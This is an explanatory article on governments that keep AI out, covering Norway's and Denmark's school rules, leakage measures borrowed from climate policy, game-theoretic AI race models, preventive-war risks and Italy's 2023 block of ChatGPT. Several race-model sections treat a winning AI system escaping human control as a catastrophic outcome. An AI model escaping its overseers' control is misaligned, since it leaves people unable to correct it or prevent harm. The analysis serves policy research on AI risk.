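# Countries That Keep AI Out: Effects on the AI Race, Other Countries and International Stability

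## What it means for a country to keep AI out

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things that until recently required a person, such as writing a report, finding a fault in a program or steering a car. Most governments want more of it, but some have decided to keep particular AI systems, uses or components out of their territory. They do so most often to protect jobs or national independence, and sometimes to protect privacy, safety or children's schooling. Non-adoption, or refusal, means a government's deliberate decision to keep AI out in this way.

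A country's decision to keep AI out can matter beyond its borders because companies and states are competing to build more capable AI. This competition becomes an AI race when each competitor fears that slowing down would let a rival get ahead. Frontier developers, the companies or state bodies that build the most capable models at a given time, lead the race. A model is the trained program at the core of an AI system.

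### Four things a state can refuse

A state can refuse to develop AI, to deploy it, to import foreign models, or to import or host the hardware. Refusing development means stopping the training of new models on its own soil. Refusing deployment means not allowing a system to be used, as India has done with driverless cars. Italy kept out a foreign model when it blocked the American chatbot ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, but Italian developers could continue their work. The hardware is the specialised chips that run models and the data centres that house them. China has turned away American chips, while Singapore and Ireland have limited data centres.

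These refusals need not go together, and they can even have opposite aims. A government may shut out foreign chips because it wants more domestic AI. This aim is called sovereign AI, which means models, chips or data centres that a country controls itself, so that no foreign government can cut them off. Foreign models are also hard to keep out, because anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters its developer has published, and run it on a private machine. A government can block a download site far more easily than it can remove the copies people already have.

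A country may have little AI because it refused it, because it lacks the money, electricity or engineers, or because somebody else denied it access. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, almost every state outside the United States and China reaches frontier models through programming interfaces and cloud services, so its supply can stop when a foreign company changes its business plans or a foreign government changes its rules. Europe's loss of American models in June 2026 was such a denial. The cause matters because a government that refused AI can change its mind, while one cut off by a foreign power has a new reason to build its own. A country that could never have afforded AI provides no evidence about the effects of refusing it, even if it later falls behind.

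### Norway's school rule

On 19 June 2026 the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced that the youngest pupils should not use AI in their schoolwork. Foreign coverage called this a near ban. The Star's *Norway imposes near ban on AI in elementary school* (2026) described standards the government would impose from late August, under which children aged 6 to 13 should generally not use AI.

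The Norwegian coverage describes a softer policy. According to Digi.no's *Klar beskjed fra regjeringen*, the government asked its education directorate to issue national recommendations. Schools should for the most part give pupils in grades one to seven no access to AI. In grades eight to ten, they may introduce it gradually once teachers know enough about it. Upper secondary pupils should learn to use it well, to prepare for further study and work. Pupils who need AI-based tools to follow their lessons keep them.

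Sørbø and Elster's *Støre vil ha KI ut av barneskolen* (2026) reports Støre's argument that uncritical use of AI makes it easier for children to skip steps they need in learning, at a time when results in Norwegian schools are already falling. The restriction affects existing practice. In a 2025 survey that Digi.no cites, 65 per cent of primary school heads and 89 per cent of lower secondary heads said their pupils used AI. The head of Utdanningsforbundet, a teachers' union, welcomed clearer guidelines but thought that removing access for every primary pupil seemed very intrusive. The government maintained its position into the new school year, and in August the education minister also asked municipalities and schools to ban AI glasses in their own rules of conduct, according to Digi.no's *Kunnskapsministeren ber skoler forby KI-briller* (2026).

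Still, Norway only recommended against one use of AI for one age group. It did not stop anyone from developing models, importing them or building data centres. In *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway* (2025), the same government's Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance had announced KI-Norge, a national arena for innovative and responsible use of AI. Denmark followed in November 2026 with guidelines that generative AI should not be used in schoolwork before grade seven, and Jyllands-Posten's *Minister* (2026) states that they are not a general ban. Of the pupils the Danish ministry asked in grades six and eight, 44 per cent used AI for school tasks, in lessons or at home. This suggests a weakness in such rules, because guidelines for teachers have little effect on what pupils do at home.

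Most refusals are partial in this way. A headline about a country that "bans AI" usually refers to a ban on one product or one group of users, so the first step is to find out which product or group it covers.

### Three questions about the effects abroad

A country that keeps AI out could slow the race by reducing developers' revenue and the number of competitors. Frontier developers pay for chips and researchers partly out of sales, so a closed market leaves them with less to spend. If the refusing country had a developer of its own, the race also loses a competitor, and those that remain may feel less pressure to rush through safety checks. But a small market provides little revenue, investors may make up for lost sales, and a rival may speed up to take the departed developer's place. Researchers use formal race models to try to work out which of these effects is stronger.

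A refusal may instead cause displacement, in which a developer, a data centre or a risky use moves to a country that does not restrict it. The danger moves too, and may grow if the new host has looser rules. How readily industries move is disputed. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, argues that they mostly stay put because innovation gathers in a few cities, such clusters are hard to build, and one crushed by regulation typically does not re-form abroad. The essay's main example is nuclear power. American regulation made new plants uneconomical, and countries that still build reactors use designs from before 1970, though American rules may not be the only cause of that.

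AI may move between countries more easily than reactors do. The essay concedes that researchers can do AI work remotely, that a finished system travels easily as software, and that simple economic models predict large gains for whoever adopts it. But training a leading model takes a lot of capital and computing hardware, which governments can track, and at several stages of the supply chain only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work. The essay also argues that a rule against inventing a technology is easier to maintain than a rule against spreading it, because once the technology exists, other countries can see that it works and have a design to copy. By this reasoning, a ban on developing AI should be easier to maintain than a ban on using it.

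Keeping AI out can create a capability gap, a difference in economic or military ability between countries that use a technology and countries that do not. A country that falls behind may later need foreign AI badly enough to accept conditions. *Sovereign by necessity?* lists limits on technology cooperation with China, security commitments and aligned procurement among the possible conditions, and reports that the United Arab Emirates accepted terms of this kind in a partnership with the United States. The Emirates had not refused AI, but their case illustrates how dependence gives suppliers leverage. A country that refuses AI today could be in the same position when it wants to buy. It would also be more exposed to cyberattacks, since attackers have near-frontier tools whether or not the defending state does.

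The gap might also lead to war. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which examines the danger from the leader's side, argues that a state far ahead in powerful AI might be able to "trample" its adversaries, and that adversaries who foresee this might start a preventive war, attacking while they still can. A country's refusal of AI raises this risk when it leaves one state further ahead of another, but could lower it if the refusing country is the one others fear. The argument rests on theories of international relations, and no state has yet fought a war to stop another's AI.

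### Measuring displacement

Climate economists have a measure for displacement that carries over to AI. They worried that a country which taxed its steelworks would merely send the steel, and the emissions, elsewhere. The definition in the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), the work of the United Nations' climate panel, is the increase in emissions outside the countries that act, divided by the reduction inside them. Put "activity" in place of "emissions" and this is the leakage rate, L, of any restriction. It follows that

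global reduction = domestic reduction × (1 − L).

Perino, Ritz and van Benthem (2021) derive the same expression in *Overlapping Climate Policies*, with an extra factor for changes in a carbon price shared by several countries. AI has no such shared price, so that factor does not apply.

In a hypothetical example, a country closes data centres with 100 units of computing power, and 30 units open abroad in response. L is then 0.3, and the world has 70 fewer units. If 100 units had opened abroad, L would be 1 and the restriction would not have reduced the world's total computing power.

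Now suppose that 60 of the 100 units move to a country with rules so loose that each unit carries twice the risk. For computing power, L is 0.6 and the world total falls by 40 units. If each unit carried one point of risk before the move, risk falls by 100 points at home and rises by 120 abroad, so L for risk is 1.2. The formula then gives a reduction of 100 × (1 − 1.2) = −20, which means that total risk rises by 20 points. A restriction can therefore reduce an activity worldwide while increasing the total risk from it.

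In climate policy, leakage rates above 1, or 100 per cent, are rare. Two of the modelling studies that the IPCC reviewed put leakage from the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, at about 11 per cent, with a combined range of 5 to 17 per cent. A third estimated 25 to 130 per cent because it assumed that large plants have a cost advantage and that buyers do not care where a product comes from. The IPCC thought such outcomes unlikely in practice, since most emissions come from activities that cannot easily move and governments tend to exempt those that can. IISD's *Addressing Carbon Leakage* cites average observed rates of 25 per cent from International Monetary Fund research and 13 per cent from OECD research.

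These averages are a doubtful guide to AI. Computing looks more like the industry assumed in the third study than like cement, because large data centres have cost advantages and, for many purposes, a model's answer is worth the same wherever the model runs. The closest climate example also involves computing. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) finds that a local ban on Bitcoin mining would in some cases raise global emissions, as happens if miners move to places with dirtier electricity.

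The effect of keeping AI out depends largely on whether a government restricts supply or demand. Perino and colleagues show that limits on production have positive leakage, sometimes above 100 per cent, because producers elsewhere increase their output. Policies that reduce demand have negative leakage, because buyers who want less of a product also import less of it. By analogy, if a country limits data centres but its citizens keep using chatbots, the computing will probably move abroad. If its citizens use chatbots less, computing falls both at home and abroad. Norway's school rule reduces demand in this way, on a very small scale.

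However, AI risk has no standard unit of measurement like the ton. Any estimate of L for AI therefore has to use a proxy such as investment, computing power or the number of users, and that proxy can move in the opposite direction from the risk.

### Four positions in the race

At the end of 2026, frontier AI development is concentrated in the United States and China. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, they control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI and produce all fifty of the top-ranked models. When a country keeps AI out, the effects abroad depend heavily on where it stands in relation to these two.

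If the leading country refuses to develop AI further, the frontier advances more slowly, at least until a rival catches up. If a close rival drops out, the leader faces less pressure and may use the opportunity to take more care or to make its lead permanent. A rival can also refuse selectively, as China has by rejecting a foreign input while it keeps racing. A possible entrant is a country that could build frontier models but has not. If it stays out, the race has one fewer competitor than it might have had, but this effect is very hard to observe. All other countries are customers. They have no frontier programme to stop, so their refusal affects the race only through lost sales and the example it sets, while any dependence that follows mainly affects the customers themselves.

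The middle powers lie between the last two groups. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) acknowledges that the term is contested. Scholars variously base it on military capability, regional influence, diplomatic conduct or a state's description of itself. For AI, a workable definition is a country that has no frontier developer but has enough market size, industry or influence to affect how others use the technology. Norway alone is a small customer, whereas a frontier developer cannot easily ignore the European Union's rules when its member states act together.

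### How far history can guide

Governments have turned down promising technologies before. *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by Matthijs Maas on the legal forum Verfassungsblog, collects cases in which technologies were delayed or abandoned. States undertook or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most. A Soviet committee ended OGAS, an early design for a national computer network. In the early 1990s, the American defence research agency DARPA dropped a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" and moved the money to more applied computing.

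Governments held back from past technologies for different reasons. Some judged a technology too costly or unworkable, others were caught up in bureaucratic quarrels, and in a few cases fear of the risks, treaty commitments or public pressure seem to have been decisive. Maas takes this as a reason to be somewhat less pessimistic about restraint in AI. He lists features that made restraint easier in the past, such as slow development with an uncertain payoff and no profitable uses in the meantime, control by a single institution, and public aversion. He finds these features weak or absent in AI.

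Maas's list of cases of technological restraint can show that refusal is possible and how it came about, but not how likely it is. Maas points out that the list probably undercounts such cases, because a technology that nobody built leaves few records and people later assume that it could never have worked. The list also leaves out technologies that states considered refusing and then adopted, so it cannot show how often restraint fails. AI Impacts, whose own list of resisted technologies overlaps with his, grants that most technologies meet no ban at all.

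The other objection is that AI is more general than almost anything on the list. A state that gave up nuclear-powered aircraft lost one weapon and kept its other aircraft, but one that gave up AI altogether would forgo gains in medicine, administration, industry and defence at once, so it would face more pressure to reverse course. This is a strong argument against expecting any country to refuse AI as a whole. It applies less to the refusals governments have actually made, because a ban on one chatbot, one kind of chip or one kind of car is about as narrow as many of the historical cases.

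Maas's survey mostly concerns whether states can hold back, and covers little of what their neighbours did next. The useful precedents for that question are cases where one country refused a technology while others went ahead, and where the consequences can be seen in trade figures, investment or military behaviour.

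## What models of an AI race predict when one country stays out

A formal model of an AI race uses a few quantities, such as how far ahead the leader is and how much the others dread its victory, to calculate what each competitor would rationally do. Nobody can measure most of these quantities, so the models cannot forecast the effect of a particular country's refusal to take part. Researchers can still use them to test the intuition that a race with fewer competitors is safer. In the best-known model, whether the race becomes safer when a competitor leaves depends on which one leaves and whether the others know about it.

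### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

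How far a team will cut safety depends on how it values each outcome. It assigns 1 to its own success, 0 to a disaster and 1 − e to a rival's success, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning in this way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, because that is the chance that its AI works. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore holds back as long as s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e), which rearranges to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader takes as many precautions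 as it can without tempting the runner-up to overtake:

s = Δ/e, or s = 1 if Δ is larger than e.

A leader can thus afford more safety when it is further ahead, and when its rivals mind its victory less.

### Why it matters who leaves

In a hypothetical race with enmity at 0.8, team A has a capability of 0.8, team B 0.6 and team C 0.3. A leads B by 0.2, so A's safety is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75 per cent. If B drops out, C becomes A's nearest rival. A's lead grows to 0.5, its safety rises to 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and the chance of disaster falls to 37.5 per cent. If C drops out instead, the chance of disaster remains at 75 per cent, because A's lead over B is unchanged.

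When the leader drops out, even out of caution, the chance of disaster can fall or rise, depending on how close the remaining countries are in capability. Without A, B leads C by 0.3 and the chance of disaster falls to 62.5 per cent. If C's capability were 0.5 instead, B would lead by only 0.1, and the closer race would be more reckless, raising the chance of disaster to 87.5 per cent.

These results assume that everyone knows who is ahead. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. Capabilities are random numbers between 0 and μ, and a high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. Every team chooses the same level of safety, μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams. With μ = 1 and e = 0.8, the chance of disaster is 58 per cent with three teams and 37.5 per cent with two. The risk falls by the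 same amount whichever team leaves, even if it is the weakest.

When capabilities are public, a race with fewer teams is also safer on average. At μ = 1 and full enmity, the chance of disaster for n teams is n/(n + 1), or 83 per cent with five teams and 67 per cent with two. But extra teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors than against one.

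In this model, the race is safest when no state knows anyone's capability, including its own. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, qualify this finding by adding luck, so that the best-placed state does not always win. When states learn each other's capabilities, those that are far apart relax, while those that are close cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless small leads almost settle the race.

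A refusal therefore calms a rival only if the rival can see it. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that uncertainty about German progress helped drive the American atomic bomb project. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. By the same logic, A keeps cutting safety after B has left the race if it suspects that B is continuing in secret.

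A wide lead is not safe in every model. In a dynamic model by Stafford and colleagues, summarised by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a wider gap lowers risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high, possibly because a hostile state far behind has little to lose by gambling. In the 2013 model such a gamble would be pointless, because the highest score always wins.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants raced each other for at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised that player's risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum set at 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers had predicted more caution at 90 per cent than at 60, but found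 no significant difference. In unplanned analyses, players took more risks after an opponent had done so, and those who were behind took more risks than those who were ahead.

The finding about opponents was robust, but the finding about position was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses. Unlike an AI disaster, the setback hurt only the player who took the risk. The experiment gives modest support to the idea that a trailing country becomes less careful.

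### Two states that can pause

In the 2013 model, a team chooses how careful to be but cannot stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states competing for superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance at almost all economically relevant mental work. Each state can either race or pause to make its system safe.

A safe victory is worth 1 to a state, and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. At W = 1, the loser gets nothing. If the winning system escapes control, both states lose C. C can exceed 1, so a state may fear losing control more than losing the race. The model also includes the capability gap between the states and a measure of technological uncertainty, σ. When σ is high, even a clear lead does not guarantee victory.

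Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of losing control and that pausing carries none. They base the 15 per cent figure on surveys, including one in which between 38 and 51 per cent of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. The figure is a judgement drawn from opinions rather than an observed rate.

Let q be the probability that the rival wins if both states make the same choice. It is one half when they are equally capable. A state keeps to a pause that its rival is also keeping if

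C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − exp(−B)) × q − 1,

and pauses even while its rival races if

C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (exp(B) − 1) × q − 1.

Here s = 0.85 is the safety of racing, and B = (1 − s)/σ measures the advantage a state gains by cutting corners. With W = 1, σ = 0.1 and equal capabilities, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. The table shows the stable outcomes calculated from these formulas for several values of C.

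| Cost of losing control (C) | States equally capable | One state ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 3 | Trust problem | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 5 | Trust problem | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

In the trust problem, each state would pause if it were sure the other would too, and would otherwise race. Diplomacy and inspections can therefore determine whether they race. Trust doesn't help when only the laggard races, because the laggard thinks it can win only by taking the risk, while the leader expects to win without cutting corners and fears a catastrophe. When both race, each fears defeat more than losing control of AI.

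The states move towards a pause when losing control would be worse or the prize is smaller. If the prize, W, falls to 0.7, the thresholds for equal states drop from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. Raising the uncertainty, σ, to 0.2 has a stronger effect, lowering them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners improves a state's chances less when luck matters more. If the assumed risk is 5 per cent instead of 15, with W and σ at their original values, the threshold for keeping a mutual pause rises to about 2.9, so a state that thinks racing is fairly safe is harder to hold to an agreement.

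One state's decision to stop can therefore end the race, but only under some conditions. If equal states face a trust problem, a pause that the rival believes in is enough, because the rival's best reply is to pause as well. If the harm from losing control seems low, the same pause gives the rival an advantage. A pause in the model also differs from a real refusal, because the pausing state is still working towards superintelligence. An equal state that pauses while its rival races keeps an 18 per cent chance of winning, which a country that keeps AI out for good would not have.

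The model also has only two players, who choose once, and the race ends when one of them succeeds. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make a stable pause less likely.

### A pause by one country and a joint halt

The more ambitious alternative is a treaty that binds every country. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A pact between the United States and China without global enforcement might hold for a couple of years before the next developer reached the frontier.

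Their draft would have the two powers lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and requires approval for those above 10^22. Groups of chips with more combined computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors could operate only in monitored facilities. The coalition would trace existing chips, restrict research into better algorithms, and use sanctions or, if necessary, disrupt a project that refused to stop. A country can refuse AI on its own without any of these measures, but its refusal doesn't restrict AI development elsewhere.

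Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. In a June 2026 paper for the Hoover Institution, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) still saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the two powers. Countries outside the frontier can currently choose their own policy, but they have no global halt to join.

### A country that only buys AI

In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Roussel and colleagues, every player is trying to build AI. Neither model includes a country that is only a customer, such as Norway or the much larger Brazil, so neither predicts what a ban there would do. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* does include middle powers, but it studies scenarios and does not solve a game. The ways a ban could affect the race, described below, are inferred from the models, and each depends on assumptions that the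 models do not test.

A country that stays out would affect the race most directly through money. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, may be a starting point for modeling this effect, because its model, as Roussel and colleagues describe it, includes the returns that states earn before the race ends. Such a model could account for customers through their effect on those returns.

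A small calculation gives a sense of scale, though all its inputs are assumptions. Suppose a country provides 2 per cent of a frontier developer's revenue, and sales pay for half of what the developer spends on new models. If the country bans the product and nobody makes up the loss, that spending falls by 0.02 × 0.5 = 1 per cent. If the spending would otherwise triple every year, the developer reaches any given level of it later by

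ln(1/0.99) / ln 3 ≈ 0.009 years,

or about three days. A bloc that provided 20 per cent of revenue would cut the spending by 10 per cent and delay the developer by about five weeks. If investors covered half of that loss, the delay would be about two and a half weeks. Slower growth makes lost sales matter more. With spending growing by half each year, the bloc's ban would cost the developer about three months.

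AI developers lose less revenue if there is leakage, for instance when a multinational moves the banned work to a foreign office and keeps paying for the same model. A single small country that stops buying AI therefore has very little effect on the race, while a bloc might delay it noticeably.

Slower development is also not necessarily safer. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most mental tasks. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI's expected arrival forward, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. Taking revenue away from the firms should therefore slow them down, but could make the outcome safer or more dangerous.

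The effect also depends on which developer loses revenue. In the example of teams A, B and C, suppose that lost sales lower a developer's capability by 0.01. A ban on A's product then narrows its lead over B to 0.19 and raises the chance of disaster from 75 to about 76 per cent. A ban on B's product widens the lead to 0.21 and lowers the chance to about 74 per cent. If capability responds to revenue in this way, shutting out the leading American model while admitting its closest Chinese competitor could slightly increase the danger. Banning both would leave the gap roughly unchanged.

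A closed market might also reduce the value of winning. If that value comes largely from sales, developers have less reason to fear a rival's victory, which lowers enmity in the first model and the winner's advantage in the second. But governments also want AI for military and political power, and a ban by a customer country does not reduce that part of the value.

When a country that could have built its own frontier models stays out, the race has one fewer entrant. In the 2013 model, this makes the race safer if nobody knows how capable the country would have been, but changes nothing if everyone knows it would have come last.

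Finally, a country that refuses AI can set an example. Roussel and colleagues point out that states act on the harm they expect from losing control of AI, and argue that this expected harm is rising. Their evidence includes the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which gathered more than 30,000 signatures, and the Bletchley Declaration of the same year, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks. However, declarations are weak evidence of what a state would give up. According to Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the only binding commitment in the Bletchley text is to meet again. A country that banned AI to protect jobs would give up more, but other governments would learn from the ban that the country feared unemployment, and very little about the danger of losing control.

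Middle powers might have more influence together. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* argues that a middle power on its own can neither compete seriously nor persuade a superpower to stop, and may have to ally with one and hope that the winner respects its sovereignty. It therefore proposes a binding agreement among middle powers that does not need the superpowers' cooperation at the start. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht doubts that outside pressure would work, since he sees no way that the American government would let another country dictate its AI policy. That is a strong objection to demanding that the United States stop, but a country can make decisions about its own market without American consent, though doing so may provoke American pressure.

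### A larger lead may frighten rivals

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, removing the leader's closest rival makes a race safer than any other change would. The only danger in the model is an accident, because the competitors cannot go to war. If they could attack each other, a larger lead may threaten the leader's rivals as well as give the leader more room to be cautious.

*Demonstrating Restraint* stresses that it is enough for adversaries to believe a state's lead might enable it to "trample" them, even if it would not. Adversaries may also count private companies as part of the state. For example, Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose program AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any person, as an extension of American power.

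Rivals may hold back because they doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will gain one, or that it would use one against them. Patell and Guest suggest that Washington could strengthen the last doubt by making public commitments or by taking measures that would make trampling very difficult. Public commitments are weak because the state makes them before it has overwhelming power and would have to keep them afterwards, perhaps under different leaders.

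The likelihood of a preventive attack is widely disputed. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give reasons to doubt that one would happen. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not destroy a rival's programme, and both China and the United States have nuclear weapons. But Rendall et al. also note that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status is already in dispute.

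The fear of an attack does not by itself cancel the case for a larger lead, because that depends on how much the lead raises the chance of war. In the worked example, B's departure lowered the chance of an accident by 37.5 percentage points. If a war would be as bad as an AI disaster, B's departure would have to raise the chance of war by roughly that much to cancel the gain. With a less dangerous starting point, the gain would be smaller, and a smaller increase in the chance of war would cancel it.

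The argument applies mainly to the United States and China, because if either withdrew, the gap between them could change greatly. A ban by a country that buys AI rather than developing it would barely affect that gap. It is also unclear whether the two are racing as the models assume. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first, and warn that American talk of a race could persuade it to start racing.

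### Whether giving up rules buys security

Governments that fear falling behind often conclude that they must drop their safety rules. Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it doesn't achieve its own aims. Dropping the rules makes sense only if moving faster for a while produces a lasting lead, if rules slow developers enough to matter, and if being first adds more security than careless deployment removes.

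Abiri's main evidence for the first point is how quickly Chinese models caught up. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China at the time. These figures are old, and some of the tests Abiri cites have a maximum score, so two models near the top can look more alike than they are. But *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian international affairs institute oiip, also describes open models closing the gap to the frontier within months, and calls this an equaliser "for now".

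A lead of a few months matters little if rivals can copy the leader's work, but it could matter a great deal if AI takes over AI research. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that the leader's advantage would then only grow. Abiri's argument against lasting leads holds as long as rivals can imitate the leader's AI faster than it improves itself, and nobody can tell from the record of 2024 and 2025 how long that will be.

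The evidence that rules do little to hold developers back is more mixed. Abiri cites the "sandbox" run by Britain's financial regulator, a scheme of supervised trials for new products that cut authorisation times by 40 per cent. Firms that completed the trials attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but stronger firms may have been more likely to complete them. In China, Baidu's chatbot waited about six months for a security assessment, though most leading models later cleared the process within weeks. Scher and colleagues estimate the entire American lead at six months, so a badly designed rule could make a developer lose its position. These examples concern rules that eventually let a product reach the market, so they are not evidence that a ban would do little harm.

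The model of Armstrong and colleagues supports Abiri's third objection. If A and B reduce their safety by the same amount, both scores rise equally and A still wins, but with a more dangerous AI. The model does not support Abiri's conclusion that the only way to win is not to play when the leader has a close rival, because if A alone raises its safety above 0.25, B has a reason to overtake it. A country can safely keep strict rules when it has a comfortable lead, when its rivals also have rules, or when it was never competing to build the most advanced AI.

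Most countries that keep AI out are in that last position. If Abiri is right about how fast AI spreads, they can adopt it later at a modest disadvantage, and any capability gap should be narrower and easier to close. Fast diffusion also limits what they can achieve by refusing AI, because developers elsewhere can soon reproduce whatever a closed market delays.

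## Italy's four-week block of ChatGPT in 2023

The race models leave out countries that only buy AI, so evidence about them has to come from real cases. Researchers know most about Italy, which lost access to ChatGPT from 31 March to 28 April 2023. The American company OpenAI had released the chatbot four months earlier. People in neighbouring countries kept access throughout, which gave economists a comparison group.

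On 20 March a fault showed some ChatGPT users parts of other people's conversations and payment details. Ten days later the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, used an emergency power to order OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, list four grounds for the order. OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data, and it had no proper legal basis for using it to train its models. ChatGPT gave out false information about real people. OpenAI also did not check users' ages, although its own terms set a minimum of 13.

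The authority restricted the handling of data but did not ban the chatbot, and OpenAI itself blocked Italian internet addresses. The order covered only one company's service, and GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that uses OpenAI's technology, kept working.

### What OpenAI changed to return

OpenAI's managers met the authority by video call on 5 April. Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) then set nine conditions, seven of them due by the end of the month. OpenAI had to explain publicly how it trained on personal data, and give people tools to object to this and to correct or delete false statements about themselves. It could no longer cite its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data. It also had to ask people connecting from Italy their age. The other two conditions, due later, were a plan for proper age verification and an information campaign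 in the Italian media.

Several of the authority's conditions applied "at least" to people connecting from Italy, so OpenAI could choose to offer the same tools more widely. It did so with the most visible one, a switch that let users everywhere turn off their chat history, which OpenAI's *New ways to manage your data in ChatGPT* announced on 25 April. OpenAI would not train on conversations started with history off, and would delete them after 30 days. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* also lists a form that let anyone in Europe opt out of training. The authority required the age check only for Italy.

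The switch is the best example of the block changing the product abroad, though the block may not have been the only cause. OpenAI already had a clumsier opt-out process and may have been planning to replace it. The changes concerned privacy, and none of the nine conditions dealt with misuse of the model or with how OpenAI tested it before release. The case is therefore only weak evidence that a country's refusal can reduce the more serious dangers of AI.

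The block left the hardest privacy question open. Lewis Silkin's *At the speed of AI* (2023) points out that it was unclear whether OpenAI had lawfully collected the personal data it had already trained on, or whether it would delete them on request. The authority kept investigating and fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) explains that the court held that Italy had no right to judge OpenAI; it did not find the company innocent. The emergency order had still changed ChatGPT within a month, but after the court's ruling, a single European regulator may find it harder to apply the same pressure.

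### Programmers with and without ChatGPT

Most of the research on the block concerns programmers, because GitHub, the largest website for storing and sharing code, publishes a timed record of what they do in public projects. A simple comparison of Italians before and after 31 March would mislead, since the following week ended with Good Friday and people may work differently before a holiday. Difference-in-differences deals with this by subtracting the change in a similar group that kept its access:

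effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before).

Suppose that the share of Italian programmers contributing code on a typical day fell from 24 per cent before the block to 21 per cent after it, while the French share fell from 23 to 21 per cent. The estimated effect of the block is the difference between the two changes, −3 − (−2) = −1 percentage point. This assumes that without the block the Italian share would have fallen by two points, as the French share did. Researchers cannot observe that directly, so they check whether the two shares followed the same trend before the block.

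Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, applied the method to over 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. They reported that Italian output, measured by releases (finished versions of a program that others can download), fell by about 50 per cent in the first two working days and then recovered. A user had about a 2.4 per cent chance of publishing a release on a given day, and the block lowered it by 1.2 percentage points. The margin of error allows for a fall of between about a tenth and nine tenths. The drop appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation, and their broader activity showed no significant change.

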